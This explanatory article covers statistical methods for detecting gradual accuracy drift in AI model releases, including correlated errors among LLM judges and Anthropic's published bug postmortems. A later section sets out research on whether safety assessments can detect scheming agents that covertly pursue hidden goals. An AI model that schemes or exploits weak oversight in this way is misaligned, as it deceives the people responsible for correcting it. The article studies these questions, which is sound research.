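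The method needs no prior knowledge of σ or d, but it needs a long record because long blocks leave few differences to average. A record of 25 releases contains only five blocks of five, which give four differences. NIST recommends overlapping blocks, with a new block starting at every score. This makes better use of the data, but the differences are no longer independent. The handbook also describes a combined method that uses the Allan variance for block lengths up to about a fifth of the record and another statistic for longer blocks. Malkin (2011), in *Study of Astronomical and Geodetic Series using the Allan Variance*, cites indications that identifying the type of noise reliably takes at least several hundred points.

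*Conservative Estimation of Inertial Sensor Errors Using Allan Variance Data* (2023) describes the standard approach for inertial sensors such as gyroscopes, which is to compute the Allan variance and judge the slopes by eye. A sensor can deliver several hundred readings in seconds or minutes, but a team that releases once a week would need almost six years to collect 300 scores. By then, the model in the running example would have lost 30 points.

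The Allan variance also cannot show whether accuracy is rising or falling. Because the calculation squares the differences, a history has the same Allan variance when read backwards.

### Fitting a slope

The direction of a change is visible only if the analysis keeps the scores in order. The simplest way to do so is to fit a straight line by least squares. If t is the release number, the slope of the line is

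slope = Σ(t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the release numbers and the scores. Late scores count positively and early scores negatively, in proportion to their distance from the middle of the record. An error that is the same in every score, such as a test that is slightly too easy, cancels out.

With independent noise, the variance of the slope is σ²/Σ(t − t̄)². For n consecutive releases the sum in the denominator is (n³ − n)/12, so

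standard error of the slope = σ√(12/(n³ − n))

Malkin gives the equivalent formula for the speed of a geodetic station. The standard error falls much faster than that of an average because each new release both adds a score and lengthens the record.

| Releases | Standard error of the slope | Drift of 0.1, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.039 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 0.021 | 4.7 |
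| 50 | 0.010 | 10.2 |

After 20 releases, accuracy has fallen by 2 points and the drift is usually detectable. The true slope is then about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so if noise is the only source of randomness, the estimated slope will pass the usual 5% significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors in about 73% of histories. A drift half as fast would take about 32 releases to reach 2.6 standard errors, by which time accuracy would have fallen by only 1.6 points.

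The fitted line also estimates current accuracy better than a moving average does. Its value at the newest release has no lag if the decline is steady, and its standard error is σ√((4n − 2)/(n² + n)). In the running example, this is 0.43 point after 20 releases and 0.28 after 50, while no moving average can get below 0.48.

The ordinary standard deviation of the scores is a poor estimate of σ because it includes the drift. After 100 releases in the running example, it would be about 3.1 points instead of 1, but the square root of the Allan variance for blocks of one score would be 1.00. Malkin recommends this measure because trends and occasional jumps hardly affect it.

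A significant slope does not always mean a steady trend. If accuracy dropped once, by 2 points, halfway through 20 releases, the fitted line would on average have a slope of −0.15 point per release, almost four standard errors from zero. Extending that line would wrongly predict further losses.

### Trends in random walks

A more serious weakness of the slope test is that its standard error assumes the scores vary independently around a line. If true accuracy follows a random walk, a line fitted to the history will usually slope even though the system has no tendency to get better or worse.

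Suppose accuracy has no drift but takes random steps with a standard deviation of 0.5 point, and the noise in each score is still 1 point. The team tests the slope with the formula above.

| Releases | Standard error from the formula | Actual typical size of the slope | Histories with a "significant" trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.039 | 0.129 | 56% |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.078 | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.055 | 90% |

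The intended share of false findings is 5%, but after 20 releases, 28% of these histories show a significant decline and another 28% show a significant improvement. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because the standard error from the formula falls much faster than the actual error. Estimating the noise from the scatter around the fitted line doesn't help much, because the line follows part of the random walk. With that estimate, about 84% of the histories would still show a significant trend after 100 releases.

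A random walk with no trend can look like a steady drift, a problem economists call spurious regression. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a straight line accounts for about 44% of the variation in a trendless random walk, however long the record. A common correction for correlation between successive errors removed only part of the bias towards finding a trend. Phillips and Durlauf (1988), in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, showed mathematically that standard significance tests do not adequately distinguish trends from random walks. The same resemblance affects estimates of clock noise. *Stability Variances* (2009) reports that subtracting a fitted drift from random-walk noise lowered one estimate of the noise by 10%, because a random walk itself looks partly like a drift.

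Another remedy is to analyse the changes between consecutive scores instead of the scores themselves. The changes in a random walk are independent of each other, so ordinary tests work again. A Reed College econometrics text describes simulations in which this brought false findings back to the expected rate for pairs of unrelated random walks. But the changes add up to the last score minus the first, so their average is

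average change = (last score − first score)/(n − 1)

and every score in between drops out. This loses nothing if measurement is perfect, since the middle of a random walk contains no further information about its drift. With noisy scores it is wasteful. In the running example without random steps, the average change over 20 releases has a standard error of 0.074, almost twice that of the fitted slope. Noise also makes successive changes depend on each other, because an unusually high score produces first a rise and then a fall. A test that ignored this dependence would put the standard error at 0.32.

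Phillips, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend*, compare ways of correcting the standard error of the slope. One widely used method allows for correlation between errors up to a maximum number of periods apart. If that maximum gap is a shrinking share of the record as the record grows, the test still finds a trend almost every time once the record is long enough. If it is a fixed share, the ratio of the slope to its standard error approaches a known distribution, which gives valid significance thresholds. They also prove that this protection fails as the analyst adds more and more curved terms to the trend.

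### Telling drift from a random walk

A valid test can prevent false findings, but the random steps still limit how soon anyone can detect the drift. Malkin shows that for long records of length n, the standard error of a drift estimate is proportional to 1/n^1.5 with white noise, 1/n with flicker noise and 1/√n with a random walk. Doubling the record length therefore divides the error by about 2.8, 2 and 1.4 respectively.

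For a random walk with steps of size s and perfect measurement, the standard error of the estimated drift after n releases is s/√(n − 1). With steps of 0.5 point and 100 releases, this is 0.0503 point, so a drift of 0.1 point per release is just under two standard errors. In the running example, the team would wait nearly two years, while accuracy fell by 10 points, before it had modest evidence of drift. More test questions would not shorten the wait, because the formula already applies to the case where the team knows the true accuracy of every release.

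Whether better measurement is worthwhile therefore depends on the size of the random steps. The table shows how many releases it takes for a drift of 0.1 to reach two standard errors, assuming the team knows the size of the steps and allows for them correctly.

| Random step per release | Perfect measurement | Line fitted to scores with 1 point of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 19 |
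| 0.2 | 17 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 121 |
| 1.0 | 401 | 481 |

Removing the noise would cut the wait from 19 releases to five if the random steps were 0.1 point, but only from 121 to 101 if they were 0.5 point. In the earlier example of selection by user ratings, the steps were at most 0.1 point, so a slope test would have worked well. A team cannot know which row applies without measuring its steps.

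The history contains some evidence about the size of the random steps. The Durbin–Watson statistic divides the sum of squared changes between successive residuals (the distances from the fitted line) by the sum of the squared residuals. It is close to 2 for independent noise and approaches zero for a random walk, and Phillips and Durlauf recommend it for checking whether a series is stable around its trend. With steps of 0.5 point and noise of 1 point, it would be about 0.85 after 100 releases, which clearly suggests a random walk. After 20 releases it would be about 1.7, well within the range that independent noise produces in so short a record. The statistic therefore cannot rule out that a random walk produced the slope at the point where the slope test usually detects the drift in the running example.

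Another check compares the Allan variance with the Hadamard variance, which uses the change from one difference between adjacent block averages to the next. A steady drift makes these differences equal, so it cancels out of the Hadamard variance. In the running example, with blocks of ten releases, the Allan variance would be 0.60 and the Hadamard variance 0.10. With random steps of 0.5 point and no drift, the values would be 0.94 and 0.52. NIST uses the Hadamard variance for rubidium clocks, whose frequency drifts noticeably, but warns that Hadamard estimates are less certain than Allan estimates. Under the handbook's limit of a fifth of the record per block, blocks of ten would need at least 50 releases.

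The team can measure the size of the random steps more directly by retraining the same release several times, since that size equals the spread in true accuracy among the copies. Noise in the copies' scores adds to the measured spread, so the team has to subtract the noise variance from the variance of the scores. Parallel copies can also shorten the wait. If the team continued four separate lines for 25 releases each, with the same selection score and perfect measurement, the average drift of the four lines would have a standard error of 0.05, about the same as for one line of 100 releases. The team would still have to train 100 releases, but it would have the answer after half a year instead of two years.

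## Averaging over repeated answers and several judges

A moving average lags because it mixes the current release with older ones. A team can avoid the lag by averaging many measurements of a single release. It can ask the model more questions, ask each question several times, or have several judges, often other language models, grade the answers. Such averages reduce errors that vary between measurements, but not an error that all the measurements share.

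### The correlation floor

Suppose that n judges score the same release, and that each judge's error has an average of zero and a variance of σ². Any two errors have correlation ρ, so their product averages ρσ² instead of zero. The squared sum of the errors contains n squares and n(n − 1) cross-products, which gives nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the mean = σ² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

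The variance of the average is σ²/n if the judges are uncorrelated, but with a positive correlation ρ between them, adding more judges only reduces it towards ρσ², never below.

Another way to express the loss is to ask how many independent judges would give an equally precise mean:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Twenty judges with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or about three, independent judges. However many judges the team adds, the effective number stays below 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

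Disagreement between judges does not reveal the errors they share. If the judges' errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, each error has a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and only the individual parts make judges differ. With twenty judges, a typical error of 1 point each and ρ = 0.3, the standard error of their mean is 0.58 point, but a team that estimated it from the spread between judges would get 0.19. If every judge were also 2 points too lenient, the mean would be another 2 points too high, but the disagreement and the correlation would stay the same, because both depend only on how the errors vary.

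If the judges are equally lenient toward every release, their leniency cancels out when the team compares releases. But if the judges also preferred confident answers, as users did in the earlier example of selection by ratings, their shared error would grow as selection made each release more confident.

### More questions and more answers

The same calculation applies to test questions that come in groups. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends restores the cross-products that the usual formula leaves out:

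clustered variance = naive variance + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every pair of different questions in the same group, in both orders. Here sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. If all the answers in a group are always right or wrong together, the group counts as one question.

Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the clustered and naive standard errors gives the number of independent questions that would provide the same precision. For the reading test DROP, where the ratio was about three, 9,622 questions provide only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. Miller also measured a ratio of 1.88 for MGSM, which consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Its 2,500 questions are equivalent to about 700 independent ones, presumably because a model that cannot solve a problem in one language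 often fails in the others too.

Asking the same question repeatedly has a limit as well. If a model answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its score is

(variance between questions + variance between answers/K) / n

In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6. Two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and six reduce it by five ninths, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Two answers to the same question have a correlation of (1/12)/(1/12 + 1/6) = 1/3, so averaging any number of them reduces the variance no more than averaging three independent answers would.

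Developers can also make a model's answers less random by lowering its sampling temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model in this example would always give its most likely answer. That removes the variance between answers but raises the variance between questions to 1/4, which equals the earlier total variance for a single answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose.

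Clustered standard errors account only for groups the analyst knows about and, like other error bars, miss an error common to the whole test. They would still improve on current practice, since, according to *evalci*, most of the literature reports scores without error bars.

### Shared mistakes between language models

Using models from different companies would help if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

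Shared errors make voting less effective, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows in a test of 15 models. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The inclusion of weaker models can hardly explain the vote's lower score on its own, because a majority of 15 independent models, each right only 75% of the time, would be right on about 98% of questions.

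Models used as judges have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. One panel had five small open-weight models, each with two prompts, and another had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions. The table applies the effective-number formula to these results.

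| Panel | Members | Mean correlation of errors | Effective number | Limit with more members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

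The forecasting figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because an event nobody could have foreseen gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but these come from earlier research.

Kohli's panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. A simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes was right on about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. More sophisticated ways to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than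 a simple majority on another.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli counts any answer that differs from the human majority as an error. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. For simulated panels of ten human annotators, the effective number was between four and six.

Ignoring the correlation can change a team's conclusions. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In one category of questions, they found a significant difference in 79% of samples when the test counted every vote as independent, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. In two other categories, the two tests disagreed in at most 2% of samples.

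A higher effective number doesn't necessarily mean a better panel. Adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight ones to the three leading models raised it from 1.4 to 3.8 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. The effective number compares a panel with independent judges of the same quality, so it doesn't measure how often the judges are wrong. On the same 400 pairs, the three leading models were wrong 8% of the time on average and the ten small judges 37%. Measuring error rates requires trusted answers, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of them to check for shared errors before relying on a panel.

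### *The Hot Mess of AI*

Repeated answers can also show how much of a model's own error is systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failing models consistently pursue the wrong goal or behave like a "hot mess", without any consistent aim. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model and split the error into squared bias and variance, much like the earlier split of mean squared error. They call the share of variance error-incoherence:

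error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Both parts are summed over all questions. A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose that a model answers a question wrongly with probability p and always picks the same wrong option when it does. Score the chosen option as 1 and every other option as 0, and measure squared distances. The squared bias is then 2p² and the variance is 2p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is 1 − p. If the model is wrong 80% of the time, the squared bias is 1.28, the variance is 0.32 and error-incoherence is 20%. (Hägele and colleagues mainly use a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, but squared distances gave similar results.)

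Averaging 32 answers reduces the error in this example only from 1.60 to 1.29, because the bias remains. A majority vote raises the share of wrong choices from 80% to almost 100%. Using 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging reduces only the variance. They add that averaging is often impractical for a system that acts in the world, because such a system cannot undo its actions and try again.

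The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 models, all available by summer 2025. The tasks were two multiple-choice tests (GPQA on science and MMLU on general knowledge), software repairs from SWE-bench and questions about safety-related attitudes. On the multiple-choice tests, each model answered every question three times with each of ten sets of worked examples. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve.

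Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting. Longer reasoning might reflect harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Instructing models to reason for longer had a much smaller effect and usually reduced error-incoherence slightly.

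The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or more incoherent, but that trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Critics and replies

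In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM argued that the paper's results on model size were mixed at best and tended to count against its headline claim. He also objected to its definition of incoherence, under which a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent. He saw no reason to conclude that such a model would not work consistently against people's interests.

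Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that such a model would be much safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. He made an exception for models whose training had directly rewarded a wrong goal. He thought a covert schemer would show up as bias. He agreed that the relation with model size was complex but maintained that the link with task length was extremely robust. A comment from the research team under RobertM's post accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. It suggested the narrower term "cross-sample error-consistency".

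In RobertM's example, variance makes up almost all of the error in a single answer, but bias can still dominate the total when a system is in constant use. If the errors add up, the systematic total nb exceeds the typical random total σ√n after σ²/b² answers, which here is 0.001/0.000001², or a billion.

The cause of the link with reasoning length is also uncertain. One alternative, from *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, is that long chains of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than short ones, so the pattern would come from the questions, not the models. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, predicts that models mostly lose track of information from early in a long task. It proposes repeating that information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears, but reports no results.

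Hägele and colleagues studied fixed models, which is a more serious limitation for a team that keeps releasing new versions. They measured variance by asking one model the same question repeatedly, so their variance doesn't show how the next release will differ. Suppose the model in the running example starts with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly and always chooses the same wrong option when it fails. Over 100 releases, that chance falls steadily to 80%. By the formula above, error-incoherence is 90% at first and 80% at the end, so most of the error within each release is random even though accuracy is drifting down.

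In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) makes the related criticism that the split into bias and variance cannot detect "epistemic drift", in which a model remains consistent and passes its usual checks while its answers gradually move away from reality. This is right for open-ended work where no correct answers exist, but too strong if the team has up-to-date correct answers, because a growing consistent error would then appear as growing bias.

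Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on a target. For open-ended versions of the safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied. They also distinguish between how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers intended, and they assume the second departure was negligible in their tasks. If a team used a panel of judges to define the correct answers, an error shared by the whole panel would become part of the target, and a model that learned to reproduce it would appear to have no bias.

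### Combining safety evidence

The same problem arises when researchers combine whole studies. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to align the next generation of agents. The results would feed into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

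Individual studies are part of the danger because much alignment research has no clear test of success, and people judge it in systematically flawed ways. Training agents to win human approval would leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. In most sciences, later experiments correct such errors, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

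The combination can also fail when every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that provide evidence against scheming but rely on the same theory of how agents behave. For example, suppose a safe agent passes each paper's test with probability 0.9 and a scheming agent with probability 0.3. If the tests are independent, ten passes favour safety by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Starting from even odds, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.002%.

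Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes as easily as a safe one. The probability of ten passes is then

safe agent: 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349

scheming agent: 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.035

The evidence favours safety by only 10 to 1, and the probability of scheming is about 9%. More papers relying on the same theory could not raise the ratio above 10, which is one divided by the probability that the theory is wrong.

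Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlation. Agents may share weights, training data and reward models; human reviewers may have the same biases; and studies may use the same methods and assumptions. They also point out that papers in a group can be jointly dependent even if no two of them are correlated, so an effective number calculated from pairs could miss this dependence. The correlations may also change suddenly if a new agent acquires an ability that many earlier papers had ruled out.

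These difficulties also affect proposed methods of oversight. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim so that a human only has to judge a small part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues object that such methods rely on the parts being easy to recombine, whereas the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities with correlated errors. Assessors could instead map the dependencies in a Bayesian network. They could also have an agent select a few key papers, but then they would have to trust its selection.

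The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how strongly errors in AI-generated research are correlated. The results on model judges make its premise more plausible, but choosing between two responses is a much narrower task than research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It reports that automated researchers could reduce ten known alignment failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, the paper acknowledges that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. It also does not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

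## Averaging over users and tasks

An overall score averages over users and tasks that a change may affect very differently. A serious loss for a few users may be too small to notice in the total, and a gain elsewhere can hide it completely. This problem is different from that of combining judges or studies, which works badly when they share an error.

### Dilution

If a change affects some requests and leaves the rest as they were, then

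change in overall score = share affected × change among the affected

Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and lowers accuracy on them by 50 percentage points, from 90% to 40%. The overall score falls by 0.008 × 50 = 0.4 percentage points.

For a measured difference between two versions to pass the 5% threshold of 1.96 standard errors 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. If each version answers its own n questions and a single mark has a variance of 0.09, Miller's sample-size formula gives

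n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.004² ≈ 88,000 questions per version

Fewer would be enough if both versions answered the same questions. The table shows the same calculation for other shares, still with a loss of 50 points. It uses each version's own variance, which raises the first figure to 90,000.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in overall score (points) | Questions per version |
|---|---|---|
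| 0.8% | 0.4 | 90,000 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 14,700 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 2,500 |
| 16% | 8.0 | 290 |

Halving the affected share roughly quadruples the number of questions required, because that number depends on the inverse square of the difference. With the running example's 900 questions per release, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting this fault only if it affected almost 9% of requests. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, which in his example is enough to detect a 3-point difference when both versions answer the same questions. A fault that lowers the score on affected questions by 50 points would have to affect 6% of the questions to produce that difference.

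### Cancellation

The change in an overall score is the sum of each group's change multiplied by its share. Suppose coding makes up 30% of requests and gets 7 points worse, while everything else gets 3 points better. The overall change is −0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 0. Adding more test questions would measure the overall score more precisely but would still show no change. If ten releases in a row each made a tenth of these changes, programmers would see a steady decline that never appeared in the overall score.

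The average score on live traffic can stay the same even when accuracy falls in every group, because the mix of requests can also change. Suppose half the requests are easy, with 95% accuracy, and half are hard, with 85%. The average is 90%. If both groups lose a percentage point while the share of easy requests rises to 60%, the average is still 0.6 × 94% + 0.4 × 84% = 90%. A fixed set of test questions avoids this problem.

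Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, tested a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving a different population, average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but in a group comprising 41.8% of the new patients it fell by 15.4%. If that group was equally common at both hospitals, its drop alone would lower the average by 0.418 × 15.4 = 6.4 points, so accuracy for everyone else must have risen slightly. Part of the problem was that the hospitals extracted emergency visit counts from their records differently.

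Retraining can produce the same pattern. Singh and colleagues also moved a model that predicts public health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, then retrained it for the whole population. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random insured person above a random uninsured one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Retraining raised the overall AUC from 69.2% to 73.0% but made the model worse for one subgroup, where the AUC was 41.8%. Updating the model only for the people who had lost most from the move gave an AUC of 74.8% overall and 66.4% in that subgroup. The two subgroup figures are very uncertain, and their 95% intervals overlap. Both experiments compare places, so they show how unevenly a loss can spread but not how it builds up over releases.

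### Measuring only the affected cases

Companies that run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to an old or a new version, have a standard remedy for dilution. They compare only the users whom the change could have affected, then multiply the difference by the affected share to get the overall effect. If a is that share and the noise is the same in both groups, the variance of the result is

a² × (2σ²/an) = a × (2σ²/n)

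Without the restriction, the variance would be 2σ²/n. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021) note in *Zero to Hero* that a share of 5% therefore reduces the variance about 20-fold. For the example fault that hits 0.8% of requests, the same formula gives 11 affected questions per version as enough, although it is only rough for such small numbers. A random sample of about 1,400 would contain that many, whereas the overall score needs 90,000.

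*Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) shows that including unaffected users always weakens the test when effects are small. But restricting the experiment to affected users can introduce bias if the change itself influences who counts as affected. At LinkedIn, about 10% of experiments restricted this way used to have this problem. One of them covered only passive users, and a better job-recommendation model made some of them look like active job seekers, so the experiment dropped them.

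The method also requires knowing whom a change affects. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) defines the affected cases as those where the two versions give different outputs, and notes that finding them all takes a lot of resources. If a server is faulty, routing records may be enough to identify the affected cases. But retraining a language model changes the wording of almost every answer, so comparing outputs would mark nearly every request as affected.

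### The cost of splitting the score

A team that doesn't know where a loss will occur can divide its test questions into groups and track each group's score. Suppose the team in the running example sorts its 900 questions into ten groups of 90. The standard error of a group's score is 0.3/√90, or 3.2 points, compared with 1 point for the whole test.

Whether this helps depends on how the loss is spread. If the entire loss of 0.1 point per release falls on one group, that group loses a full point each time. After 50 releases, the model would answer only 40% of that group's questions correctly, while the overall score would still be 85%. With noise again held constant, a slope test on that group would be as likely to detect the decline after about ten releases as a test on the overall score is after 20. The overall score is still worth keeping, however, because if all ten groups decline equally,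 each loses only 0.1 point per release against noise of 3.2 points, and a test on a single group would need about 43 releases to have the same chance of detecting the decline.

Tracking more groups also produces more false alarms. With limits at three standard errors, a false alarm occurs about once every seven years for one weekly score but about once every 37 weeks for ten. Limits at 3.6 standard errors would restore the original rate, but a group's score would then have to fall 11.5 points below its expected value to raise an alarm. This is still more sensitive than tracking only the overall score, which would reach its limit only if a single group lost 30 points.

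Significance tests need a similar correction. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. Holm's method sorts the p-values and, with ten groups, compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of findings that are false. The *evalci* library applies either correction to every comparison, including any that a user might prefer not to report. In the case where one group takes the whole loss, a simple correction for ten groups would lengthen the wait from ten releases to about twelve.

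The group with the largest measured loss is likely to have had bad luck as well, so its measured loss probably overstates the real one. Singh and colleagues' method therefore uses one part of the data to find a suspicious group and another to test it. The user must also choose a minimum group size and a minimum loss in advance, because people learn to ignore frequent alarms about trivial changes. Even with 8,000 simulated cases from each of two populations, the method found a change confined to one subgroup in only 56% of datasets. Two more general tests found it in 26% and 6%.

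This often makes results by category hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main with GPT-4o on several kinds of forbidden content. The newer model was significantly better in two categories of illicit advice and significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI attributes three other declines to "natural noise". That may be right, but a small real loss in a small category would usually look the same as noise.

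### Three bugs in August 2025

Companies can report only the failures they find, so published cases show how such failures happen but not how often. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

The first, on August 5, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the affected responses were. If their quality fell by 50 points, as in the earlier example, the average would have fallen by 0.4 points at the start and 8 points at the peak. On Amazon's platform, where the fault affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet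 4 requests, the average would have fallen by less than 0.1 points.

The average per request is also a poor guide to how many people a fault affects. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

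Two more bugs arrived on August 25 and 26. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or produced obvious errors in code. The other sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word. Its effects depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Discarding the most probable word tends to make answers worse, so the effects would not average out to zero, even though they looked like random error.

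Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback and did not investigate until late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its tests had not shown the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

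The case is good evidence that a fault can harm many users for weeks without standing out in a company's usual measurements. It is weaker evidence that dilution was the main reason, because a test that never passes through the faulty servers has an affected share of zero, and adding questions would not reveal the fault. The three overlapping bugs were also all sudden changes in the infrastructure that ran the models, not drift through retraining.

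Anthropic fixed the routing and reversed the other changes. It also promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Another wave of complaints followed about half a year later, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three product changes.

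| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 | April 20 |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the reasoning effort to make responses faster. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, but users disliked the result. The deletion bug came from a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

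The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final answer. Weeks of testing showed no decline. Anthropic later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If this means a drop of 3 percentage points from 90% accuracy, detecting it reliably would take about 1,800 questions per version if results were not paired by question. A 3-point drop in one of ten equally weighted evaluations would lower their average by only 0.3 points.

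Searching through many instructions and evaluations will also turn up some drops by chance, and Anthropic does not give a margin of error for this one. Chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in two models.

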